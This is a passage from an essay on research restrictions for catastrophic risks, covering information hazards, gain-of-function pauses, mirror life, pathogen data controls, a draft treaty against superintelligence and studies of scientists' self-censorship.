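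Precaution can also take a milder form, such as a pause with a deadline and an independent assessment. Supporters of such a pause don't have to claim that the research must stop until someone proves it harmless. Stirling (2016), who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, complains that even academic writers often pay little attention to the form precaution takes in practice.

### Evidence too dangerous to publish

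Lipsitch and Inglesby could publish all their figures because an accident rate doesn't help anyone make a virus. A critic who fears deliberate misuse may not be able to publish all her evidence. If she has noticed an easy way to make a pathogen deadlier, her best evidence is an information hazard, a term coined by Bostrom. He distinguished dangerous data, such as a genetic sequence, from dangerous ideas, which can be harmful even without the details. The critic can leave out a sequence fairly easily, but she may not be able to explain her fear without revealing the idea. Bostrom also warned that drawing attention to a fact can be dangerous even when the fact is already public.

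Claims about misuse are hard to check even without secrecy. Holm (2017), in *The Bioethicist Who Cried “Synthetic Biology”*, argues that writers have given the imaginary terrorist in a garage almost mythical powers to design a pathogen, grow it, prepare it for release and spread it unnoticed. When the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released anthrax in 1993, the attacks failed so completely that investigators learned of them only two years later. Holm adds that a smaller attack would probably come first and lead governments to tighten controls. This is a fair challenge to estimates like Esvelt's, which count people who could assemble a virus but not those who would want to release it. But Holm's argument is less reassuring about a contagious virus than about anthrax, because infected people would spread the virus and even the first successful attack might be catastrophic.

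Full publication is the best way to find mistakes. Tegmark and Bostrom could correct the collider argument, and Klotz could redo Fouchier's arithmetic, because the reasoning was public. If a committee had kept these calculations secret, the errors might have survived. Publication also lets people see whether officials are using danger as a pretext. But nobody can withdraw a dangerous recipe after publishing it.

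Confidential review keeps the dangerous details from most people and lets reviewers use classified intelligence. But the public then has to trust the reviewers and whoever chose them, and a small group with the same training may miss the same things. *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation* (Inglesby and Lipsitch, 2020) proposed that the government make its reviews of the most dangerous experiments transparent and publish them in advance.

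A compromise is to publish part of the evidence and show the rest only to people who need it. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* reports that, in the H5N1 dispute, approved researchers were to receive the details left out of the published papers. But this is hard to arrange. Evans and colleagues quote the US biosecurity board's admission in 2016 that efforts to develop such a system had been "to date unsuccessful".

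Outsiders can check much of a claim of danger even when some of the evidence must stay secret. A critic with hazardous evidence can publish her estimates of how many people could misuse it, how likely they are to try and how many might die, and withhold only the method. Reviewers who see the method can then report whether it supports her estimates, name themselves, declare their interests and explain any disagreement. Ord and colleagues recommend a "blue" team that tries to assess a risk objectively and a "red" team that tries to demonstrate the danger, with each criticising the other. When the evidence of danger is secret, a third team should try to show that the work is safe.

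Even then, a claim that ten people have checked deserves less confidence than one that thousands could have checked, because secrecy raises the formula's probability that the argument is flawed. Secret evidence may therefore justify a short delay while more reviewers look at it, but is a poor basis for a permanent ban. If a critic won't show her evidence even to reviewers she trusts, nobody is obliged to stop work because of her claim.

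### What critics owe their audience

A critic should give a range as well as her best guess, and list the assumptions behind them. Lipsitch and Inglesby did this well. Fouchier also showed each step, and admitted that he had simply assumed that his cabinets and training reduced the risk tenfold. But he had no data for this large reduction, which favoured his own case, and he still called his estimate "conservative", a word that should mean the true risk is unlikely to be higher.

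Ranges often disappear when other people repeat a claim. Howdle (2023), in *Pathogenic Research*, reports a 0.01% to 0.6% chance of a pandemic "per lab worker per year". The lower figure is per laboratory and the upper one is per worker, so neither calculation produced that range. Howdle also says that a researcher should expect to cause an average of 2,000 deaths a year, although Lipsitch and Inglesby gave that number for a whole laboratory. Critics can state the units prominently and object when allies get them wrong.

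Corrections may also fail to reach people who relied on the original figures. Selgelid's ethical analysis, *Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), quotes a summary that still gives the uncorrected range of 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths, a year after the erratum. A critic who finds a mistake in her own figures should therefore tell the people who relied on them, particularly officials. Lipsitch and Inglesby had submitted their article to the biosecurity board as a public comment, so a correction in the journal alone might not have reached everyone using the article to make a decision. A critic who changes her mind should explain why, as should a researcher who once called a virus extremely dangerous and now calls the risk negligible.

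She also shouldn't invoke catastrophe just to be more persuasive. Holm thinks predictions of mass death are a legitimate reason for carefully targeted precaution, but that writers also use them to make their work seem more important than other people's, or to frighten readers into accepting surveillance and harsh laws. Someone who says millions may die should be able to explain why her proposed measure would save them.

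Finally, she should disclose what she stands to gain. Fouchier declared that he worked on these experiments, that American and European public funders paid for them, and that he held a patent related to influenza research. Critics should likewise declare jobs at campaigning organisations and grants from foundations that fund work on catastrophic risk, so readers can decide which assumptions to check first.

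## How widely may a restriction be drawn?

A good reason to stop one experiment may not be a good reason to stop related research. People who agree that nobody should build a mirror bacterium can still disagree about whether chemists may make mirror proteins. Each additional kind of work that a restriction covers needs its own justification, either that the work is also dangerous or that the restriction would fail if people could still do it.

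### The Dickey Amendment

In 1996, a spending-bill rider later named after Representative Jay Dickey barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) from advocating gun control. Lawmakers can reasonably want a public health agency to stay out of political campaigns, and the rider's wording, "advocate or promote gun control", did not mention research. A CDC scientist could still have tested whether locking guns away prevents deaths, as long as she didn't campaign for a law requiring it. But until 2018 the agency treated the rider as a ban on all research into gun violence.

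Heather Douglas told New Humanist that this case was an example of a "mushy" restriction. The word "promote" has no clear boundary. If a study found that background checks save lives, an opponent of gun control could say that publishing it promoted gun control. An official might get into trouble for approving the study but would probably hear no complaint for rejecting it. Congress had also taken $2.6 million from the CDC's budget, the amount the agency had spent on gun injuries the year before. Officials may therefore have understood the wording and still concluded from the cut that Congress disliked the research.

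New Humanist somewhat overstates the harm in saying that 20 years of potentially life-saving research were lost, because the rider applied to one agency's money and other funders could still pay for studies. But the rider was a rule against lobbying, and it had stopped scientists from counting injuries.

### Four tests

Douglas accepts that scientists and governments may sometimes stop supporting a kind of research. She thinks such a ban has to be explicit, precise and known to everyone, and that people must be free to ask whether it is still needed. In practice, a restriction that meets her conditions would have these features:

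- **A stated end point.** Researchers should know what would have to happen for the restriction to end. The scientists who withheld the botulinum sequence, for example, were waiting for an antitoxin. Otherwise its supporters can add a new condition whenever somebody meets the old one.
- **Known exceptions.** The rule should name the neighbouring work that people may still do. If the 1996 rider had expressly permitted research into the causes of gun injuries, a nervous official could have pointed to that sentence.
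- **A way to appeal.** Someone who did not make the original decision should hear the appeal, and there should be a deadline. A scientist with a three-year grant can't wait two years for an answer.
- **A date of review.** Supporters of the restriction should have to defend it again. Spending riders expire with the annual bill, but Congress kept renewing this one, so it is better if the reviewers also have to publish their reasons.

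These tests can't settle how much research a restriction should cover. A five-year ban on all of chemistry could pass every one of them.

### Mirror organisms and virus data

Scientists proposed a narrow limit on mirror life research. It covers self-replicating mirror organisms, and complete genomes or sets of proteins for them, but no other mirror molecules. A chemist developing a mirror drug can easily tell that the limit doesn't cover her work.

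The disadvantage is that the limit takes effect late. Laboratories may lawfully master most of the steps towards a mirror cell, leaving less work for anyone who later decided to break the rule. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* notes that there is no established way to decide which research to restrict and which only to monitor. RAND is assessing the technical steps one by one and asking experts to forecast the next ten years. The limit should move to an earlier step, such as the disputed mirror ribosome, only if work of this kind shows that the step brings a mirror organism much closer.

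Bloomfield, Black and colleagues propose an intermediate design in *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (*Science*, February 2026). They want governments to control access to some data about viruses, because AI models trained on the data might help someone design a more dangerous virus. Newsmax quotes their claim that limiting access to "a narrow band of new and sensitive pathogen data" would be enough.

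*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper that shares several authors with the *Science* article, gives the details. It sorts data into five tiers. The lowest tier holds the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. The highest covers data on viruses from families that could cause human pandemics, specifically data from which a model could learn what makes a variant more contagious, more harmful or better at evading immunity than known natural strains. For the top two tiers, approved scientists would send their code to a secure computing facility and take away only results that someone had checked.

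There is some evidence that the data matter. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model of genomes, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus), and the model did badly on tasks involving human viruses. Some of the people who wrote the workshop paper then trained it further on viruses that infect humans, and it became better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. A developer who leaves out such data therefore achieves little if anyone else can download them. Jassi Pannu, an author of both papers, says in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that legitimate researchers should have access, but that nobody should post such data for anonymous download.

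The band is wider than "narrow" suggests. The second-lowest tier may include new genetic sequences from any virus that infects eukaryotes, so a botanist who sequenced a tomato virus might have to put the data under managed access. The controls at that level are fairly light, such as download logs and limits on how much data a person can take at once. But the tomato virus would be included only because a model might learn general patterns from it.

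The class of dangerous data could also be larger. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that the most useful data are laboratory measurements of what a virus's genes do, but they admit that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If sequences are enough, controlling the measurements won't help much. Jaime Yassif, of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, calls it an open question how broad the controls need to be. It seems best to begin with the top two tiers, where the connection to a pandemic is most direct, and to add others only if experiments show that excluding their data from training makes models less dangerous.

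Bloomfield and colleagues are more convincing about procedure. They point out that the committees controlling access to genetic data at the National Institutes of Health can take months to decide, that scientists have found some of their decisions arbitrary, and that appealing is difficult or impossible. Under their proposal, an independent board would set the rules, which would also apply to privately funded scientists. Researchers would be guaranteed a decision by a deadline and could appeal to a neutral body.

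They would also lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. This is sensible because vaccine developers need the data at once, but it should happen automatically, since a board reviewing each case may be too slow. Nobody can take the data back when the outbreak ends, so the exception is permanent in practice.

### A treaty against superintelligence

In November 2025 four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty, to be led by the United States and China, that would halt progress towards artificial superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI so much more capable than humans that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The treaty would prohibit training an AI system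 with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require supervision above 10²². Some widely used models of 2025 were trained with four or five times as many operations as the upper limit.

Article VIII of the draft also restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or make the treaty harder to verify. It lists four kinds:

- better training methods for general-purpose AI, if they would greatly increase its abilities or reduce the computing power it needs;
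- methods of training AI across scattered computers that would let people avoid supervision;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

An international technical body would classify each restricted activity as either controlled, meaning that governments monitor it, or prohibited. Governments would have to stop prohibited research and could not fund, teach or publish it. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted if it did not advance general abilities.

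Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they argue that a ban on large training runs would soon fail unless research is restricted too. By their figures, better methods cut the operations needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a system that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need only 10²² after about 4.2 years, because 3 to the power of 4.2 is about 100. Nobody would be supervising a run of that size. Their draft lets people own, without inspection, AI chips with the combined computing power of 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their maximum speed, 16 H100s could finish the run in about 15 days. If research continued unrestricted, governments would have to keep lowering the limits until they were monitoring home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it is possible.

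Progress can also come in jumps. When the transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared, it cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

This is a strong argument, but only for someone who already accepts that the world should stop building more capable AI for many years. It also assumes that methods would keep improving at the rate they did before the ban on large training runs. Researchers often need those runs to test whether a new method works, so the ban might itself slow the research. If it did, governments would have more time before they needed Article VIII.

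### Precedents in secrecy law

The closest legal precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about making nuclear weapons is "born secret". It is restricted from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen, until the government releases it. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the doctrine violates the constitutional right to free speech. A 1951 law also lets officials forbid inventors to publish, or even use, their own inventions.

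Scher and colleagues cite these laws as evidence that governments can adopt such controls, not that the controls work. But AI research has more in common with cryptography, which they also mention, than with bomb design. US arms export rules held back private work on cryptography until 1996, and the same kind of mathematics now protects online shopping. A restriction on general-purpose methods can cause harm in areas its drafters never considered.

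### How much computer science it would reach

The draft's definition of AI covers computer systems that perform tasks requiring "cognition, planning, learning, or taking actions". Scher and colleagues admit that this may be too broad and needs refining to clearly exclude spellcheckers. They avoided a narrow definition because researchers could escape it by inventing a new kind of AI. That worry is fair, and the definition alone prohibits nothing, since Article VIII applies only to work that advances towards superintelligence or undermines verification.

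But a researcher often can't tell whether her work does either. Hospitals can use a technique called federated learning to train a shared model without pooling their patients' records, and Bloomfield and colleagues recommend it as a safeguard for virus data. But a computer scientist who made federated learning much more efficient might also have made it easier to train a powerful AI outside supervised facilities. Someone who speeds up a standard optimisation algorithm for airline schedules could have the same difficulty, because training an AI is an optimisation problem too.

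The text is also broader in one place than the reason given for it. The commentary justifies the limits on chip manufacturing as a way to prevent new methods of making *untracked* chips, but the article itself covers every advance in making AI chips, including those at factories that inspectors already monitor. An engineer who reduced waste at such a factory would be doing restricted research. Limiting the clause to methods that would help someone avoid tracking would weaken the treaty only slightly.

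The number of people affected depends on which clauses are kept. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, while the main chip companies employ about a million people, most of whom aren't researchers. Verification would also affect people who don't do restricted work, since inspectors could interview people in adjacent fields and monitor where they are employed.

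None of the three designs passes every test:

| | End point | Exceptions | Appeal | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mirror organisms** | Compelling evidence that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous | Mirror molecules, most synthetic-cell research | None described | Regular, no date |
| **Virus data** | None stated | Existing data, pathogens in an outbreak | Independent body | Regular, no date |
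| **Superintelligence treaty** | None in the treaty text, which sets an unlimited duration | Research on specific applications | Researchers can ask for changes, but no independent body hears them | Every three years |

The treaty needs these safeguards most because it restricts the most. Its commentary suggests conditions for lifting the halt, such as a years-long record of success in making AI systems safe, but the articles do not include them. The technical body's director can extend the limits on research immediately if waiting would be a security risk, and the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. Either country can veto a decision to relax the limits. A better draft would let researchers appeal to an independent panel, and would make each item on the list of restricted research expire after three years unless the technical body renewed it and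 published its reasons. The ban on training superintelligence could continue in the meantime.

### Slippery slopes

An argument for stopping research before it becomes dangerous requires a claim about where the research will lead. Pamuk (2021), in *Risk and Fear* (*Journal of Applied Philosophy*), finds this kind of argument in calls to halt research on geoengineering and on killer robots, which are weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. The argument is that research will lead to deployment, deployment would be wrong, and so we should not do the research.

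In *Researching at the Top of a Slippery Slope?*, the philosopher Daniel Callies (2019) examines both premises for one form of solar geoengineering, spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. He doubts the first, that research must lead to deployment. Only about one in nine drug compounds gets from research to development, and South Africa built a nuclear weapon and then dismantled its programme. To defend the second premise, a critic has to show that the serious reasons against deployment will always outweigh any serious reasons for it, however bad climate change becomes. Callies thinks we might need more research to know that.

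He is right that deployment is not inevitable, but *Slippery slope arguments as precautionary arguments* (Andow, 2023) says a critic need only show a *credible threat* that research will gain momentum and that the people deciding on deployment will then give too little weight to evidence of harm. Scientists want their projects to continue, funders want to justify past spending, and a new institute has a reason to promote its own technology. South Africa's decision does little to weaken this argument, because the United States used an atomic bomb three weeks after its first test.

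Even a credible threat has to be compared with the risk of not doing the research. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that a cooling technology would be disastrous, and that research would reveal this. If the research goes ahead, and there is a 10% chance that its momentum leads governments to deploy the technology anyway, the risk of disaster is 2%. If the research stops, and there is a 15% chance that a desperate government uses the technology without understanding it, the risk is 3%. A critic who wants to stop the research has to show that its momentum is the greater danger.

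Callies proposes a regulator who must approve each move, such as from the laboratory to a field trial. Andow's conclusion similarly rules out a serious research programme only if no effective regulation can control the momentum. When Callies wrote, no regulator oversaw geoengineering research. On Andow's version of the argument, that would be a reason to set one up before starting a large programme, but hardly a reason to stop computer modelling.

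The argument for a wide restriction is strongest when nobody could stop the work later. A laboratory that creates a mirror bacterium has already made the thing that might escape, and Scher and colleagues think the same is true of superintelligence. Cooling the planet would take years of flights that other governments could see and oppose. Killer robots fall in between, because an army has to decide to use them, but it may decide in secret and it already wanted the weapon. A restriction should therefore begin at the last point where someone independent could reliably stop the work. Anyone who wants it to begin earlier should have to explain why that later check would fail.

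Fumagalli (2025), in *A novel type of precautionary argument for situations of severe uncertainty*, also defends such precautionary slippery-slope arguments. Pamuk goes further, arguing that governments may restrict research because the public fears it, even before there is enough evidence of harm. In Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts*, she says that society or its authorised representatives should decide collectively about very high-risk research.

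Public fear matters because frightened people are already being harmed, and they are entitled to an explanation from those who want to expose them to a risk. But people can fear harmless research, and campaigners can make them fear it more. Public fear could justify delaying an outdoor experiment for a year while officials consult the people nearby, but it would be a poor reason to ban a whole field indefinitely, because the fear may fade once people learn more about the work.

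## What discouragement achieves and what it costs

When others discourage a researcher's work, the researcher can give it up, postpone it, move it elsewhere or continue it under another name. Only giving it up removes the danger for good. Postponing it helps if someone uses the time to make the work safer. Renaming it may increase the danger, because regulators can no longer find it. Social scientists have documented all four responses, but almost none of the research they studied could have caused a catastrophe.

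### What researchers avoid

In 2002 and 2003 the sociologist Joanna Kempner interviewed 41 academics, mostly from leading American departments, about what people in their fields would not study or publish. *Forbidden Knowledge* (Kempner, Perlis and Merz, 2005) reported that nearly half felt constrained by formal rules, but that informal pressure affected them more. Several worked on yeast or mice instead of dogs because they feared animal-rights activists. One knew of a graduate student who lost a job offer over earlier work on race and intelligence. 42% said critics had targeted their research.

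In a longer article about the same interviews, Kempner, Merz and Bosk (2011) report that 28 of the 41 interviewees thought scientists should seek and report the truth regardless of its ethical or social implications, while 23 thought society had a right to limit what scientists study, so at least ten must have agreed with both statements. The interviewees had learned what to avoid mainly from stories about colleagues who got into trouble. A drug researcher described someone who lost state funding for a study of controlled drinking by alcoholics and then left the field, although scientists in other countries often did such studies.

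These percentages don't apply to scientists in general, because the team chose fields likely to be controversial and only 43% of the people they approached took part. The interviews may also have missed many projects that researchers had decided against, since few researchers in the pilot interviews could easily remember one.

Clark and colleagues cite a survey of American faculty in which 34% said that peers had pressured them to avoid controversial research and 25% said they were very or extremely likely to censor themselves in academic publications. They argue that scientists do much of the censoring, often to protect other people. In a database of campaigns against scholars, they found 64 cases in which academics had targeted a peer's scholarship, and nearly all involved worries about harm. The database comes from a group that advocates for free expression and employed at least one of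 the paper's authors. The paper reviews other people's data and covers mostly psychology and social science, so it can't show how often fear of a catastrophe leads to censorship.

### An attack that cost nobody a grant

In July 2003, Representative Patrick Toomey tried to cancel five NIH grants, four of them for research on sexual behaviour, and lost by two votes. That autumn a congressional staffer mistakenly sent the NIH a conservative lobbying group's list of more than 250 grants. The NIH reviewed and defended them all, and no scientist lost any money.

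About three years later, Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, surveyed the 162 scientists whose grants critics had named, and 82 replied. They had responded in several ways:

- 51% removed words such as "gay" and "needle-exchange" from later applications. One wrote, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'".
- 7% changed their studies to make them less sensitive, for instance by studying married couples instead of sexual minorities.
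- 17% dropped studies or chose not to renew them.
- Four people changed jobs. Two took posts with guaranteed salaries, one left academic research and one moved abroad.

Resnik's argument about threatened censorship would predict this. About 10% of the scientists felt proud to be on the list, and another 37% felt pride mixed with anxiety and anger. Some said the attack had strengthened their commitment, but even they censored themselves.

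Kempner had no comparison group, so some of these scientists might have dropped the same studies anyway. They were also recalling decisions from years earlier, and people with strong feelings may have been more eager to reply or more afraid to. Three people refused to take part because they feared someone would subpoena the data.

Scientists most often responded by renaming their work, so Kempner couldn't use a keyword search to check whether the NIH was funding less research on sexuality. Renaming would matter more in pathogen research. Under the American policy of July 2026, a scientist has to declare whether her own project might be dangerous. A scientist who fears that label has a reason to describe her project in a way that avoids it.

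### Economists and the flagged words

In early 2025, US agencies began screening grants for flagged words, including "diversity", "women" and "climate crisis". *Science under Threat?* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026) examined whether economists then avoided the words in working papers, which they can post without any official's approval. Only 17.7% of the American papers acknowledged federal funding, but many of their authors worked at universities that depended on it.

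For each paper, an AI model judged whether the abstract used a flagged word in connection with gender, race or the environment. Let *H* be the share of such papers at universities that rely heavily on federal money, and *L* the share at American universities that rely on it less. The estimated effect is

(*H* after − *H* before) − (*L* after − *L* before)

so anything that changed both groups equally cancels out. The result was a fall of 2.5 percentage points. Only about one paper in nine used the words in this way, so the fall was fairly large in relative terms.

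On average, then, the more exposed economists avoided the words rather than using them more in defiance of the government. But the evidence is not strong. If the list had no effect, chance would still produce a difference this large about 5% of the time. An earlier draft put the fall at 3.4 points. When Rohner and colleagues instead tracked the same economists from before the list appeared to after it, and compared them by where they worked, the fall was only 1.2 points and could easily have been chance. They found no change when they counted every flagged word regardless of meaning, though this is a poor measure because economists use "equity" for company shares and "bias" for statistical errors.

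About half of the fall came from papers whose main question concerned gender, race or the environment. Such papers are hard to write without the flagged words, so some economists may have dropped the subject, although this half of the result is not statistically significant on its own. Economists at the more exposed universities used fewer flagged words about the environment but seem to have written about it as much as before, which suggests they described the same subject in different words. The data end in June 2026, about a year and a half after the screening began, so they don't show whether economists have given up a topic or are waiting for another government.

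### Delayed, moved or lost

In August 2001 the US government limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to existing cell lines. In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) used publication and citation records to estimate the effect on American science. According to the think tank ITIF (2012), they found that American output was 35% to 40% below the expected level. The recovery after 2003 came mainly from scientists at elite American institutions and those with partners abroad.

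ITIF calls the policy a ban on federal funding, but Furman and colleagues note in an earlier draft that it allowed the first federal money for this research. The estimate therefore measures the effect of limited funding, and an outright ban might have had a larger effect. The missing 35% to 40% was not necessarily lost to the world. A paper that an American laboratory didn't write in 2002 may have come out in another country, or in America a few years later. *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune*, an opinion article in The Scientist, argued that the policy had increased stem cell research worldwide by prompting states, companies and philanthropists to pay for it. California's spending makes this believable, but the total could have risen without the policy.

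Influenza researchers have mostly faced delays. In early 2012, during the dispute over the ferret experiments, they announced a 60-day pause in work that could make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals. According to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, the pause lasted more than eight months.

The government's 2014 funding pause was broader. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* explains that only the health department had funded the disputed projects, but the pause applied to every federal agency, so a scientist couldn't apply to another one. Agency heads could exempt research that was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, told the New York Times in 2017 that the pause had halted 21 projects and that the NIH had since made exceptions for ten.

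His figures don't show what happened to the other eleven. Some may have waited more than three years, until the health department lifted the pause in December 2017, as *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* recounts. Others may have ended or found money elsewhere, since the pause didn't bind foreign governments or private donors.

### Whether careless researchers take over

People who say that a halt merely leaves the field to less careful researchers are claiming both that the careless will ignore the halt, so it achieves little, and that it increases the danger. Suppose nine careful laboratories each have a one in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and a tenth, careless laboratory has a one in 1,000 chance. The total risk is about 0.109% a year. If the nine stop and the tenth carries on, the risk falls to 0.1%, so the halt removes only about 8% of the risk but adds none.

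A halt observed only by the careful laboratories would add risk if the careless one expanded, or if the careful ones had been keeping it in check. Let *s* be the share of the original work that continues after a halt, including any that moves elsewhere, and let *m* be the average risk of the remaining projects divided by the average before the halt. Total risk rises only if *sm* is greater than 1. If a halt cut output by 40%, *s* would be 0.6, and the remaining projects would have to be more than about 1.67 times as risky on average for total risk to rise. If half of the missing work moved abroad, *s* would be 0.8, and the threshold would fall to 1.25.

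None of these studies measured how careful the researchers were. Kempner found no obvious difference in seniority or discipline between the scientists who censored themselves and those the attack had emboldened, though 82 people may be too few to reveal one. Rohner and colleagues found no sign that senior and junior economists responded differently. Elite institutions led the stem cell recovery, which suggests that careless researchers didn't take over the field, though researchers at elite institutions can be careless too.

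Clark and colleagues warn that forbidding a subject to credentialed scientists may give extremists a monopoly over it. This is a serious worry for race and IQ, because anyone can publish bad statistics online, but less so for research that needs a specialised laboratory, a large budget and a trained team. The nearest example is Stardust's entry into solar geoengineering after Harvard gave up its experiment, and nobody has shown that Harvard's decision led to Stardust's entry. The evidence doesn't support a general rule that halts backfire. Anyone proposing a halt should find out who else could do the work and whether they would want to.

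### What makes a halt hold

In a column for the Indian newspaper Mint, the lawyer Rahul Matthan suggested that the halt on mirror life research held because of five conditions. The field was small. No commercial money had gone into the dangerous part of it, and no state had staked its competitive position on developing mirror life first. Scientists agreed that the harm would be impossible to contain, and the pioneers were willing to abandon their own work. He doubts that the halt would have held without all five. In his view, AI meets none of these conditions, which would explain why development continued after thousands of people signed an open letter in March 2023 asking for a six-month pause.

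Matthan asserts these conditions without testing them. If mirror life meets all five and AI meets none, any one condition or any combination could explain the difference between the two cases, which leaves 31 possible explanations. Narrowing these down requires cases that meet some of the conditions but not others.

Agreement that a harm is uncontainable may be necessary for a permanent halt but not for a short one. Scientists kept to the recombinant DNA halt even though Berg and his colleagues thought the hazards needed examining, not that they were impossible to contain. The influenza pause of 2012 also outlasted its deadline while researchers were arguing about whether the work should continue.

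Szilard's first campaign for secrecy, in 1939, failed because the team in Paris refused, even though nuclear physics was a small field with little commercial money in it. This supports the condition that the pioneers must be willing. In 1940, rivalry between states helped him keep results secret, but it also gave physicists a reason to continue the research.

The halt on mirror life has required scientists to give up little so far. It would face a harder test if mirror ribosomes became profitable for making drugs, because commercial money would then fund work close to building a mirror organism while the field was still fairly small. If scientists still refused to build one, the absence of commercial money would seem less important than Matthan thinks.

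### When the deterred work is the dangerous work

One of the scientists Kempner interviewed in 2002 and 2003 said that "every microbiologist knows not to make a more virulent pathogen." If this unspoken rule stopped someone from making a virus that could cause a pandemic, few people would regret the lost experiment. A chilling effect is harmful when it deters work that would have done more good than harm.

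Let *d* be the share of deterred projects that are dangerous, *h* the expected net harm from each dangerous project, and *b* the expected benefit of each of the others. Deterring them all does more good than harm if *dh* > (1 − *d*)*b*. If *h* is 99 times *b*, this is true whenever more than 1% of the projects are dangerous. With a catastrophe at stake, deterrence can seem worthwhile even if very few of the deterred projects are dangerous, so a critic who uses this argument needs good evidence for *h*.

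She also has to consider that some of the deterred work may protect people from the danger she fears. The scientists in Kempner's study avoided research on condom use and other ways of reducing harm that could have helped prevent HIV infections. Alarm about pathogens could likewise drive away people who develop vaccines or test safety equipment. Officials may also go well beyond what a rule requires, as the CDC did in response to the Dickey Amendment.

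Pressure can also hide evidence that the danger is small. Clark and colleagues explain that a field can reach a false consensus by discouraging one kind of result. Suppose six of ten studies would find a hazard minor and four would find it serious. If four of the reassuring studies never appear, readers will see four warnings and two reassurances. This gives critics of mirror life another reason to welcome the proposed experiments on immune evasion, even when the scientists running them expect to prove the critics wrong.

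Fear is a poor way to stop even experiments that should be stopped. It doesn't deter scientists who enjoy controversy, as some in both of Kempner's studies did, and those it does deter may never learn why the work is dangerous. Kempner, Perlis and Merz point out that formal rules are relatively visible and open to political change, whereas informal pressure leaves few traces. If an experiment is too dangerous, a narrow written rule is better than a general sense that the subject is bad for one's career.

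### Disasters that never happen

Clark and colleagues allow that concern about harm may be reasonable when the harm is extreme and demonstrable, as with research that makes a pandemic more likely. They want scientists to forecast the harm from controversial research and then check their forecasts against what happens. This could work well for claims about stereotypes or public attitudes, but pandemics are so rare that checking forecasts about them would take a very long time.

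Suppose a field has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a restriction halves that chance. The chance of twenty years without a catastrophe is about 98% without the restriction and 99% with it. Twenty quiet years would therefore give the restriction's supporters and opponents almost no evidence about whether it worked.

Researchers can instead count more common events, such as laboratory infections and dangerous experiments worldwide. They can also follow individual projects. The 2014 pause halted 21, few enough to trace every one. The agencies carrying out the 2026 policy could keep a list of the projects they refuse to fund, and pay an independent team to find out five years later which ended, which moved and which reappeared under a new title.

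## What professional codes and institutional roles allow

A virologist who thinks an influenza experiment could start a pandemic may say so at a conference and try to persuade the scientist planning it to stop. If she also referees his papers, runs his department or works for the agency that funds him, she may be able to stop him without persuading him. Each of these positions gives her power for a particular purpose, such as checking whether his results are sound. If she uses that power secretly or for another purpose, she may be abusing it, even if her objection was proper at the conference.

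Professional and international bodies have written codes relevant to such cases. Most of these codes can't be enforced, but they are the closest thing scientists have to agreed rules.

### What the codes protect and what they ask

The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) agreed its main code, the *1940 Statement of Principles on Academic Freedom and Tenure* (1940), with an association of colleges. The code entitles university teachers, and researchers who don't teach, to "full freedom in research and in the publication of the results". When they speak as citizens, they should be accurate, restrained and respectful, and make clear that they don't speak for their university. The code includes no expectation that they consider whether their research could kill people.

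In a statement on biosecurity that more than 60 academies endorsed, the InterAcademy Panel, a network of national science academies, declared that scientists have an obligation to do no harm (IAP, 2005). It said they should always consider the reasonably foreseeable consequences of their work, and that a clear conscience doesn't justify ignoring possible misuse. But under the statement, scientists have to refuse research only if it has "only harmful consequences for humankind", and hardly any research meets that description. The ferret experiments did not, since their defenders could point to possible benefits for public health. Wain-Hobson, in *Cutting edge not bleeding edge*, complains that the statement had no means of enforcement and that the academies didn't promote it. He is right that it contains no penalties, though IAP offered it only as guidance for people writing their own codes.

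UNESCO's *Recommendation on Science and Scientific Researchers* (2018), which its member states adopted in November 2017, applies to researchers in companies as well as universities, and to technicians, students, funders, peer reviewers and publishers. It protects researchers' freedom to defend the truth as they see it. In return, researchers should disclose conflicts of interest and consult communities their research may affect.

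The International Science Council, a worldwide body of scientific organisations, similarly states in its statutes that scientists need freedom of movement, association, expression and communication, and that they have a responsibility to recognise the possible harms of their work as well as its benefits. The council's predecessor, ICSU, concentrated on the freedoms until 2011, when it explicitly recognised responsibilities as well.

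WHO's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of life sciences* (2022) says that harm can arise at any stage, from the first idea for a project to the use of its results. WHO therefore wants scientists, institutions, funders and editors to help control the risk. The framework doesn't set specific standards for any of them.

The AAUP's "full freedom" and IAP's obligation to do no harm mostly apply to different people, so they conflict less than they seem to. The AAUP limits what a university may do to a professor, while IAP advises the professor on how to use her freedom. As Kitcher argued about research on group differences, a researcher can have a duty to refrain from a project even if nobody else may stop her.

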